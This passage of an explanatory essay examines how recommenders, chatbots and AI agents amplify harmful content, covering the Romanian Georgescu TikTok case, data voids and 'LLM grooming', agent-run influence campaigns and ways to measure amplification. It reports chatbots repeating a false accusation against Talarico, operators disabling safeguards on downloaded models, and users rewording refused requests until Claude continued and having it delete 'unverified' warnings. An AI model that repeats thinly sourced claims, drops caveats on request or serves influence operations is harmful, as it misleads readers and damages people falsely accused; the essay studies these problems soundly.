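Prosecutors indicted Peșchir on 9 October 2026. Ilie (2026), in *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*, reports that he is charged with 874 acts of bribing voters: 868 TikTok gifts to 105 users and six cryptocurrency transfers to two people. Prosecutors say Peșchir paid influencers to support Georgescu during long live streams and disguised the money as rewards for creative work. They also say he gave gifts to viewers who declared their support, until users came to believe that a vote for Georgescu would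 earn them a gift.

Transcripts from the case, reported in Pricop's *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (2026), suggest that the arrangement began when Peșchir approached a volunteer who was collecting signatures for Georgescu and offered his services. A later message from the candidate's account said that the sender was deleting the conversation and advised Peșchir to do the same. Mediafax's *L-ai plătit pe Makaveli?* (2026) reports that when Peșchir was asked privately whether he had paid Makaveli, a well-known TikTok creator, he answered that he had "checkmated" them on TikTok. If genuine, the messages bear on what Peșchir did and perhaps on what the campaign knew. The court has yet to rule, and prosecutors can prove that he bribed voters without showing that anyone backed him.

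A conviction in Georgescu's own trial would not settle who boosted him on TikTok, because the case concerns alleged actions against the constitutional order. On 6 August 2026, the High Court let the case proceed against him, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and twenty others (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Potra's group allegedly planned to infiltrate protests after the annulment and provoke violence (Mares, 2026, *Călin Georgescu va fi judecat pe fond*). The second hearing took place on 28 September (Stoian, 2026, *Călin Georgescu îl atacă pe Siegfried Mureșan*). In November, prosecutors also indicted Georgescu in a €1 million fraud case (*Romanian prosecutors indict former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu*, 2026).

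The annulment may not depend on naming a sponsor. On 24 November 2026, the Romanian presidency restated the court's three grounds in reply to a report by AUR, and none of them mentions Russia. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026) lists them as the opaque use of digital technology with hidden funding, election advertising without the legally required labels, and a candidate's declaration of zero spending despite heavy exposure. A court can establish all three without deciding whether Russia was involved.

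The presidency conceded that the court's evidence was incomplete at the time but said later checks had confirmed it. Critics remain unconvinced, and on the second anniversary of the ruling, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, called the annulment a black stain on the court's history in an interview with Novacovici and Hera (2026), in *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*. Many people voted for Georgescu sincerely, and the annulment cancelled their votes along with any that hidden promotion had won. No finding about the sponsor would show whether the promotion's effect was large enough to justify this.

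### Speakers who do not know their sponsor

A sponsor can also skip the fake accounts and pay real people to speak. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, traces how Russia came to do this in American politics. In 2016 it used an invented writer to place articles in real independent news sites. In 2020 it recruited freelance journalists, including some Americans, who wrote for left-leaning readers without knowing whom they were working for. In 2024 it channelled money to prominent right-leaning American influencers. US prosecutors charged two RT employees with covertly funding and directing the American company involved, and several of the influencers said they had been deceived about the source of the money.

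These campaigns are hard to detect from their content. Someone who checked the authors in 2020 would have found real journalists, and the influencers of 2024 already had large audiences that trusted them. Brandt argues that Russia wanted to use this trust.

A speaker who doesn't know who the sponsor is remains responsible for what they say, but not for the sponsor's purpose. If one of the freelancers had falsely accused someone of a crime, the accusation would have been just as false and harmful with an honest publisher. But a journalist who writes sincere criticism of a politician for what seems to be a small news site hasn't agreed to help a foreign government divide voters, and it would be unfair to blame her for doing so.

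The strength of this excuse depends on why the speaker didn't know the truth. A freelancer who receives a normal fee from a plausible editor has little reason or means to investigate. An influencer with a large income and a lawyer can investigate more, and should if the fee is far above the usual rate or nobody can say who the investor is. Someone who avoids asking because the answer might end the payments has a much weaker excuse than someone who asked and was deceived. Once speakers learn the truth, they are also responsible for what they do next, including whether they tell their audience.

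Influencers can disclose that they are being paid even if they don't know where the money ultimately comes from. If the Romanian prosecutors are right, the influencers at Peșchir's live streams knew they were receiving money to support Georgescu. By staying silent, they would have misled viewers about their own motives, whether or not there was a foreign sponsor.

Whether sponsored content is authentic also depends on how much the sponsor controls. A paid commentator who says what he would have said anyway is still speaking for himself, so his content remains authentic even though the money lets him produce more of it. An influencer who reads out a script as her own opinion is not speaking for herself. Between these cases, a sponsor may choose the topics and leave the opinions to the speaker. It may also fund only sincere speakers whose views suit it. This changes which opinions the public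 hears without changing what anyone says. The sponsor is responsible for that selection, and the speakers may never learn of it.

### Two opposite errors

When a campaign amplifies authentic content, people may blame the real speakers it used. Readers of Hamilton 68 took everyone on its list for a Russian bot or troll, although Berger had written at the launch that some people hold pro-Russian views sincerely and came to them in other ways. Before the annulment, Romanian regulators went further and told TikTok that "all materials containing Calin Georgescu images must be removed", according to a TikTok letter quoted by the House Judiciary Committee. Such an order covers ordinary supporters as well as secretly paid influencers. TikTok refused to remove private citizens' posts supporting him.

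The opposite error is to excuse a campaign because its speakers are real. The Hamilton 68 list included ordinary Americans, but that doesn't mean the Russian accounts Twitter later identified were harmless, or that nobody should have looked for them. Undisclosed payments to influencers in Romania aren't acceptable just because thousands of volunteers were sincere. They wouldn't be acceptable even if all the money proved to be Romanian, because voters who mistook a paid endorsement for a spontaneous one were still misled.

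Both errors come from giving one verdict on a whole network. In the shopkeeper's town, an investigator who saw the resident's exact words on 300 fake accounts might think she was part of the operation, when the agents had copied her. The platform might leave those accounts alone because the post they share was written by a real neighbour under her real name. The investigator could clear the resident of running the network by checking who posted first and who controlled the accounts, but the resident would still be responsible for naming the wrong man.

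## How do recommenders, chatbots and AI agents come to amplify harmful content?

The recommender, the chatbot and the operator's agents each came to spread the accusation against the shopkeeper through a different process.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

A social network has far more posts than anyone could read, so its recommender works in stages, starting by gathering candidates. When Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, the company said it picked about 1,500 candidates for each visit from hundreds of millions of posts. On average, half the posts in a user's feed came from accounts the user followed. The recommender found the rest partly by looking at what those accounts, and people with similar tastes, had reacted to.

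A machine-learning model then estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate, repost it or reply to it. The recommender multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a repost × chance of a repost) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

It sorts the posts by score, filters out some, such as those from accounts the user has blocked, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In Twitter's 2023 version, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. X has since changed its system, but these weights still work as an example. Suppose a man in the town opens his feed, and the candidate posts include a photograph of the summer fair and the resident's accusation. The probabilities in this example are invented.

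| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the fair | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.195 |
| Accusation, before the fake accounts act | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.165 |
| Accusation, after the fake accounts act | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0.480 |

At first the photograph ranks higher. Then the operator's 300 accounts repost the accusation within a few minutes, and some also reply to it. The accusation becomes a candidate for more people, because the recommender selects posts that are attracting activity. The model also raises its predictions, because posts with many early reposts have usually gone on to attract more. The accusation's score nearly triples, and it overtakes the photograph.

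From then on the operator may not need to do anything, because some of the real people who see the post react to it sincerely, and their reactions keep its score high. If real people ignore it, the predictions fall again and the post drops in the ranking. Platforms also try to discount activity from accounts they suspect of being fake, so such a burst often fails.

The formula has no term for whether a post is true. A neighbour who replies that the shopkeeper was with her at the time still adds to the activity around the accusation, and with these weights a predicted reply counts for as much as 27 predicted likes. Designers can partly offset this by penalising posts that users are likely to report. Twitter's 2023 weights included −369 for the chance that a user would report the post. If the model put that chance at one in a thousand for the accusation, its score would drop from 0.480 to 0.111,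 and the photograph would return to first place. But this safeguard depends on users recognising the harm, and a hostile crowd can also report a truthful post to lower its ranking.

The recommender would have promoted the accusation just as much without an operator if it had angered enough real people. In either case, no employee chooses the post, but employees do choose the recommender's weights, which determine which kinds of posts it tends to promote.

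### From a web search to an answer

A chatbot can draw on the web as well as on what its language model learned in training, which may be months out of date. When the man who has heard a rumour asks what the shopkeeper did, the chatbot's software turns his question into search queries and copies passages from the results into the text the model works from. This step is called retrieval. In the next step, generation, the model produces an answer that fits both the question and the passages. Models have learned to judge sources to some extent, but the procedure doesn't require them to check anything.

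The method is weakest in a "data void", a topic that people search for but no reliable page covers yet. In the shopkeeper's town, the police have published nothing and no newspaper has covered the robbery. A search for the shopkeeper's name finds the resident's post and the fake accounts' copies of it, and the copies can look like confirmation. The man's question makes a false answer even more likely, because it assumes that the shopkeeper did something.

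Chatbots once avoided many such mistakes by declining to answer. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after gaining access to the live web. The share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent.

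These figures are less bleak than they look, because much of the increase may come from chatbots attempting more questions, including hard ones. If they had answered every question in 2024 as well as they answered the ones they accepted, they would have repeated about 26 per cent of the claims. The share of correct responses also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent, assuming that every answer either rejected the claim or repeated it. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found the problem was worst during breaking news. That is when people most want an answer and reliable pages are scarcest.

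### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, and accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The group had made a similar false accusation against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in the previous election cycle.

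Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention the matter.

The question was awkward because somebody had, technically, accused him. A chatbot could have answered truthfully that an anonymous account had posted a video the day before and that no reliable source had confirmed it. That answer would have required checking only how much evidence there was, not whether the video was fake. Brandt argues that companies should make their chatbots flag thinly sourced topics like this, as many search engines already do.

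On 21 October, the day of NewsGuard's test, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that Zyon Lewis, whom the video purported to show, had said it was not him. Anyone who asked a chatbot about the video before that article was online and indexed was asking in a data void.

Chatbots cope much better with old falsehoods than with new fakes. In tests between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently resisted well-known election conspiracies, such as rigged voting machines. However, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Fact-checkers have written about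 rigged voting machines for years, but they have not yet covered a new fake video, and a chatbot is unlikely to detect the fake by examining the video itself.

### Deliberate seeding or accidental uptake

Brandt says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 wanted chatbots to repeat its claim or aimed the video at users of X and benefited from the chatbots by accident. The case for deliberate seeding is stronger for another Russian effort, a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard concluded that the network was trying to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly, a practice researchers call "LLM grooming". When NewsGuard asked chatbots about claims the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims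 33 per cent of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own small test of chatbots on Kremlin-linked claims and found little evidence of grooming. Only 5 per cent of the answers contained false claims. According to Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* (2025), 8 per cent referred to Pravda websites, mostly to debunk them, and these references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots use dubious sites when they can find little else. A user would have to ask about an obscure topic in specific terms to come across such a site.

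Much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard started with claims it knew the network was pushing, and some of its audit questions imitate a user who wants propaganda. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter a false answer.

Alyukov and colleagues have good evidence that such answers are rare, but weaker evidence about their cause. If somebody were seeding the web to influence chatbots, the effort would work best on topics with few competing pages, so the references would also cluster in data voids. A data void explains why a chatbot used a page, but not why somebody put the page there. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research which found that hostile states may be seeking out data voids to influence chatbots.

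Experimenters can establish what caused a chatbot's answer by creating the data void themselves. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes 56 invented claims, such as that small aircraft are always red. The researchers discarded conspiracy theories that overlapped with existing harmful ones, to avoid spreading the latter. They checked what ChatGPT said about the topics beforehand, then produced a web page for each claim with distinctive made-up details. If one of those details later appears in an answer, it almost certainly came from the page. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues could trace an answer so directly, because real propaganda claims appear in many places.

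Other research suggests that the supply of reliable pages affects whether models repeat false claims. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that models rejected 93 per cent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 per cent of the others, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Fact-checks probably caused part of the difference, but fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims that journalists have also covered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fact-checks. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

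NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with the search engines they are replacing. Journalists and NewsGuard researchers took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or by actors aligned with them, and asked about each in a neutral way ("did this happen?") and a leading way ("why did this happen?"). Six chatbots rejected the false claims about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers. In 18 of 120 web searches, the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries above the search results did worse than either the chatbots or the web searches, though Google's were mostly right and Bing's mostly wrong.

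Google objected, fairly, that such questions are rare in normal use. The test also counts one sound search result as a success, even if the user never clicks on it. Still, a chatbot with web access seems no less safe than a page of links for checking a foreign propaganda claim, at least in English.

The remaining failures often involve a chatbot that misidentifies the source of a claim. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, but the story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI added a caution only in the sixth paragraph. When asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Copilot answered the same question with the same propaganda but did not tell the user where it came from. It used an article from AmigoNews.net, which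 NewsGuard found to be part of a network of 13 fake news sites.

### Agents that run accounts

AI agents can supply the false engagement that a recommender responds to. In September 2026, the New York Times reported on influence campaigns in which agents did nearly all the work. According to a version of the story titled *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), groups in Iran, China and Israel downloaded Chinese models, switched off their safeguards in most cases, and used them to build hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted about politics. American officials said this was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

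Officials attributed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to states and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities, and nearly 80,000 people followed them. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. The agents did not need to invent the memes because other people had already made them popular.

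Descriptions of the IntelEye campaign differ. An American security official said that the firm's agents had created thousands of accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Maor Sellek, a co-founder of the firm, told the Times that it had bought 10,000 accounts for the agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that the agents' comments did little to boost engagement. The firm has reason to play down its effect, but the officials also called the campaigns crude.

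Downloaded models remove one possible check on harmful use. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, pointed out that people can run them on their own hardware, where no company can shut them down. Someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT goes through the developer's servers, so the developer may notice harmful use.

### Engagement as a service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an amplification platform that a user built with Claude to manipulate elections, mainly in Malaysia. Anthropic linked the user's account to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to the platform. The software managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and was designed to make them look genuine. It also combined census data with millions of voter records to target voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty.

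The control panel let users set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views to support the prime minister's account. The panel also recorded millions of views and likes for a senior official, but the operators' own software produced those figures and nobody has verified them. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had spread to real communities.

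Artificial views may do less to raise a post's ranking than buyers expect. Twitter's 2023 formula gave posts higher scores for predicted likes, reposts and replies, and a post with a million views but hardly any reactions would tend to score poorly in a system that learned from reaction rates. But X displays the number of views under each post, so a large number can make a politician seem popular to readers and journalists, whatever its effect on ranking.

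The platform also published a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, whose software rewrote real Malaysian reporting under invented bylines. It republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without crediting them. The platform's operators invented allegations against an opposition politician.

A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude in a similar way for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and often rewrote a real story with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted the articles. The agency designed the articles partly to rank well in search engines. A page that ranks well is also more likely to reach a chatbot that searches the web, though Anthropic doesn't suggest that the agency was targeting chatbots.

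In these cases, people had made the important decisions before the model did anything. A Kenyan operator who ordered posts in batches of 50 supplied the topic, message and hashtags, and used Claude to make the posts sound spontaneous. The same method was used to advertise shops. Claude decided more in an operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization. The operation's members stored approved sources, banned words and other instructions in files that a shared agent consulted each time, so it could keep producing content without anyone directing each session. People had still given the agent its instructions, though perhaps weeks earlier and without any particular post in mind.

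Claude sometimes flagged harmful requests. It refused to help with one of the Malaysian dossiers after identifying it as material for political defamation, but the operators reworded their requests until they could continue. In a Russian state-media operation, Claude marked claims as unverified. The user told it to remove these warnings and present the claims as confirmed, so the eventual readers never saw them.

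### Whether agents start to boost one another

All these operators wanted their accounts to work together. Agents might also start coordinating on their own, and then nobody would have ordered the coordination that investigators look for. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens in simulated social networks.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) placed agents running an influence campaign among agents imitating ordinary users. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their shared goal. In a second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they discussed and voted on a strategy. The better organised the campaign agents were, the more they interacted with one another, repeated the same messages and amplified content at the same time. But just telling them who their teammates were produced almost as much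 coordination as letting them deliberate.

The researchers gave the agents a campaign to run, and the agents worked out for themselves that boosting their teammates would help. An operator can therefore get coordinated behaviour without asking for it. But the campaign still prompted that behaviour, so an operator who assigned one could reasonably expect the same result.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave language-model agents political and personal profiles and let them post, repost and follow one another on a simple simulated platform. The agents formed partisan clusters, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more extreme voices gained disproportionate influence. This pattern came from many separate decisions to repost and follow, although no agent had been given a campaign or told to amplify extreme content.

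Human users produce similar patterns, and language models have learned from human writing, so the agents may have been imitating partisans because their profiles told them to. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a third experiment, which did not involve politics. The researchers repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them when both chose the same name for something. Whole groups settled on one name without central direction, and some groups strongly preferred particular names even though individual agents had shown no such preference at the start. Testing agents one at a time may therefore miss how they will behave as a group. Here too, though, the setup may partly explain the result, because the researchers rewarded the agents for agreeing.

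These experiments make it plausible that agents with similar goals will amplify the same items, even if their operators have never been in contact. An investigator who saw the matching behaviour might wrongly infer a single organiser. However, none of the experiments shows agents on a real platform spontaneously cooperating to spread a harmful claim.

### Choice, knowledge and instruction

| | Who chooses the item | Who could know it is harmful | What people asked for |
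|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | The ranking software, based on reactions from real and fake accounts | The platform, once it reviews the item or receives a credible report | Engagement in general |
| Chatbot | The search engine selects pages and the model selects claims, after a user picks the topic | The company, through testing; the model can sometimes detect weak sourcing | An answer to a question |
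| AI agent | The operator, or the agent in pursuit of the operator's goal | Usually the operator; sometimes the model, and a developer that can see its use | The spread of an item, or a goal that the item serves |

A recommender that promotes an accusation against a shopkeeper is the clearest case of amplification nobody asked for, because its designers asked only for engagement. The platform can't know the post is harmful until somebody looks at it, and with hundreds of millions of posts, that usually happens only after the post has begun to spread.

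A chatbot is better placed to notice a problem because its model processes the words of the claim and its sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better response when a user asks them to look at the evidence again. Evidently, they can often do better with the information available to them. In a data void, even a careful model may be unable to tell whether a claim is false, but it can still notice that everything it has found goes back to one post. The user wants information and usually has no wish to spread anything.

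With agents, someone nearly always wanted something amplified. The shopkeeper's enemy is an easy case because he picked the post and ordered the reposts. If he had told his agents only to "make people angry about crime in this town", they might have found the accusation themselves, and he might not have learned of it until after the fire.

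## How much of the spread and the harm is due to the amplifier?

Suppose the accusation against the shopkeeper had received 200,000 views by the time of the fire. The resident's friends would have read it without anyone's help, so the operator and the platform did not cause all of those views. To estimate what an amplifier added, an investigator compares the item's actual exposures (an exposure is one showing of one item to one user) with the number it would have had otherwise, which is the baseline:

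amplification ratio = exposures with the system ÷ exposures under the baseline

A ratio of 1 means that the system made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that it held the item back.

### Choosing a baseline

The platform can count the 200,000 views, but the baseline is harder to set because someone has to decide what would have replaced the recommender. The table shows three possibilities, all with the operator's agents still active. The numbers are invented, like all the figures about the shopkeeper.

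| What replaces the recommender | Views of the accusation | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed: users see posts and reposts from accounts they follow, newest first | 5,000 | 40 |
| No promotion: users see the post only if they visit the resident's page or follow a link | 400 | 500 |
| Random feed: every recent post in the region is equally likely to appear | 20 | 10,000 |

The recommender did the same thing in all three rows, yet the highest ratio is 250 times the lowest. The random feed gives such a large ratio because it would hide nearly every post from the author's friends, so almost anything people read would count as heavily amplified. The middle row is closest to Keller's definition of amplification as exposure beyond basic hosting and transmission. Most researchers prefer the chronological feed, partly because a platform could actually offer it. But it isn't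 neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most often, which could be an operator with 300 accounts.

A random feed is more useful for comparing groups. If one party writes a tenth of all political posts, about a tenth of the political posts shown in a random feed would come from that party. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz, 2025) used this kind of baseline for 436 German politicians and found that X's default feed over-represented the extremes of the party spectrum. The feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party.

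*Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, an audit of X during the 2024 American election, used another baseline. Its "mean amplification ratio" compares how often an account appears in the feeds of left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts with how often it appears in the feeds of politically balanced ones. The ratio therefore measures only the effect of personalisation. If X promoted a politician's posts equally heavily to everybody, the ratio would be zero, even though the politician would have gained a very large audience.

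### Experiments on Twitter and X

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4 per cent of the other users. They measured a tweet's reach by the number of people who saw it, not the number of times it appeared, and counted it as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. They expressed amplification as the percentage increase in reach over the chronological group, so 0 per cent means equal reach and 200 per cent means three times the reach.

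The researchers looked at tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, and in six of the countries it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada it increased reach by 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals, and in Britain by 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. However, when the researchers calculated the increase for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party.

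Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. If ranking doubles the reach of two politicians in the same party by showing both to the same new people, the party's combined reach grows less than if it shows each to different new people. The size of the amplification therefore depends on whether one counts by politician or by party, even with the same baseline and data.

Huszár and colleagues also found that far-left and far-right parties, including the AfD, generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties. This finding is compatible with Grabowicz's result, although the two seem opposed, because the studies used different baselines and Twitter's owner and code both changed between them.

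The control group was still exposed to some amplification, a weakness that affects nearly all research of this kind. Its members saw whatever their friends retweeted, and the friends had often found those tweets in a ranked feed. The researchers therefore expected their figures to be too low.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets without knowing which feed they came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall, a moderate difference, and by 0.75 among political tweets. Ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

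Milli and colleagues found that users valued the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one, which is evidence against the argument a platform might make that people like angry tweets. The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, which suggests that ranking adds anger beyond what users would choose on reflection. However, while the third feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side than the ranked feed, it contained about as many on the other side.

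Both studies describe what users saw. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also measured how the feed affected users' political views. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points more likely to view President Zelenskyy negatively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

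The researchers trace this asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and users who followed them kept seeing their posts after ranking was turned off. By the end, people assigned to the ranked feed would have found 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never left the chronological feed. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they had chosen it, so they may also differ from the other participants in ways the researchers could not measure.

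If that explanation is right, a chronological feed is a poor baseline for anyone who has used a ranked one for years. The accounts they follow are partly a result of past recommendations, so switching ranking off for a few weeks removes only some of the recommender's influence.

These experiments are also limited because they change some people's feeds and leave everyone else's the same. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated what might happen if everyone switched from a ranked feed to a chronological one, using a model fitted to Italian retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In every month they simulated, users' attention spread over more accounts and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. The model is only a rough guide because it overstates how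 segregated the real debate was, but no experiment on individuals could have detected this change.

### What test accounts can show

Platforms rarely let outsiders run experiments on their servers, so researchers often study recommenders by creating accounts and recording what appears. This works well for showing what a recommender can do. The Romanian digital rights group ApTI set up four new accounts to follow the country's 2025 presidential election on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Three posed as adults and followed only the candidates, and one posed as a minor and followed only educational and gaming content. None liked or shared anything. EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) reports that during the period before the vote when Romanian law forbids campaigning, 80 per cent of the posts in the minor's TikTok feed had political messages.

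The posts shown to a single account give a regulator good reason to question TikTok, but they don't establish how many Romanian minors saw similar posts. One account can't represent all of them, and real teenagers like, share and skip posts.

Auditors can make their accounts behave more like people, but then the behaviour affects the result. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns which actions, such as liking or skipping a video, bring more of a chosen kind of content. The software got TikTok to serve about twice as much negative mental-health content as it served to a control account. A vulnerable user might well steer the feed the same way without meaning to, though the experiment can't show how many do.

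Even small choices at the start can matter. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes an experiment with automated Twitter accounts that behaved identically but were given different first accounts to follow. Those that started with a right-leaning source stayed on the conservative side, while those that started with a left-leaning one drifted towards the centre. An auditor who had tried only one starting point would have reported a different bias.

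Real users can donate their feeds instead. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* used this method and found that ranking made far-left friends' tweets 21.8 per cent more visible to far-left participants. Only 51 participants were far-left, and the true figure could plausibly be between 5 and 43 per cent. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

In the shopkeeper's case, a test account with the accusation at the top of its feed would prove that the recommender had promoted the post to somebody. It would not show how many views the post got (200,000) or how many it would have got in a chronological feed (5,000). Only the platform has the logs to count the actual views and a realistic chance of estimating the chronological ones.

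### Dividing the views

The operator's agents and the recommender both amplified the accusation. The table shows the number of views the accusation gets with and without each of them. In the cases without the recommender, a chronological feed replaces it.

| | Recommender off | Recommender on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents off | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Agents on | 5,000 | 200,000 |

The recommender's amplification ratio is 3 with the agents off and 40 with them on. Both figures are calculated correctly, so a platform that wanted to look harmless could publish the lower one, and a lawyer for the shopkeeper could quote the higher one.

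Measuring each party's contribution by the views lost without it can count the same views twice. The post had 200,000 views. It would have had 3,000 without the agents and 5,000 without the recommender, so this method attributes 197,000 views to the agents and 195,000 to the recommender. That makes 392,000, but together they added only 199,000 to the original 1,000. The agents would have added 4,000 on their own and the recommender 2,000. The other 193,000 needed both, so the method counts them twice.

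In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a joint result, now called the Shapley value. One imagines the parties joining one at a time, notes how much each adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order. Here there are two orders:

- If the agents join first, they add 4,000 views and the recommender then adds 195,000.
- If the recommender joins first, it adds 2,000 views and the agents then add 197,000.

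The agents' average is (4,000 + 197,000) ÷ 2 = 100,500, and the recommender's is (2,000 + 195,000) ÷ 2 = 98,500. These add up to 199,000. Each party gets what it would have added alone plus half of the 193,000 views that needed both.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that always divides the whole total, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, gives interchangeable parties equal shares, and gives consistent answers when separate totals are added together. These conditions are reasonable, but they leave much undecided.

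The Shapley value splits the joint views equally because it gives both orders of arrival the same weight. But the recommender was running long before the operator arrived. Someone who thinks the actual order matters would credit the recommender with 2,000 views and the agents with 197,000. A critic of the platform could reply that its engineers knew operators would exploit bursts of activity and built the recommender anyway, so the platform shouldn't benefit from having come first. The Shapley value can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't take knowledge or intention into account.

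The result also depends on who counts as a party. So far the resident's post has been treated as background, but without it there would have been nothing to amplify. If she is included as a third party, the calculation attributes about 68,300 of the 200,000 views to her, 66,300 to the agents and 65,300 to the recommender. Her share is the largest, although her friends accounted for only 1,000 views and she had no idea what the other two would do. Treating her as background makes more sense if the question is who spread the post than if it is who caused the whole affair.

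Only one of the four numbers in the table was observed. The other three are estimates, and a mistake in any of them changes the shares.

### Three hundred accounts and one operator

Suppose the recommender starts promoting a post after 100 reposts, and all 300 of the operator's accounts reposted the accusation. If any one account had not reposted it, the other 299 would still have triggered the recommender. By that reasoning, none of the 300 reposts made a difference, even though together they plainly did.

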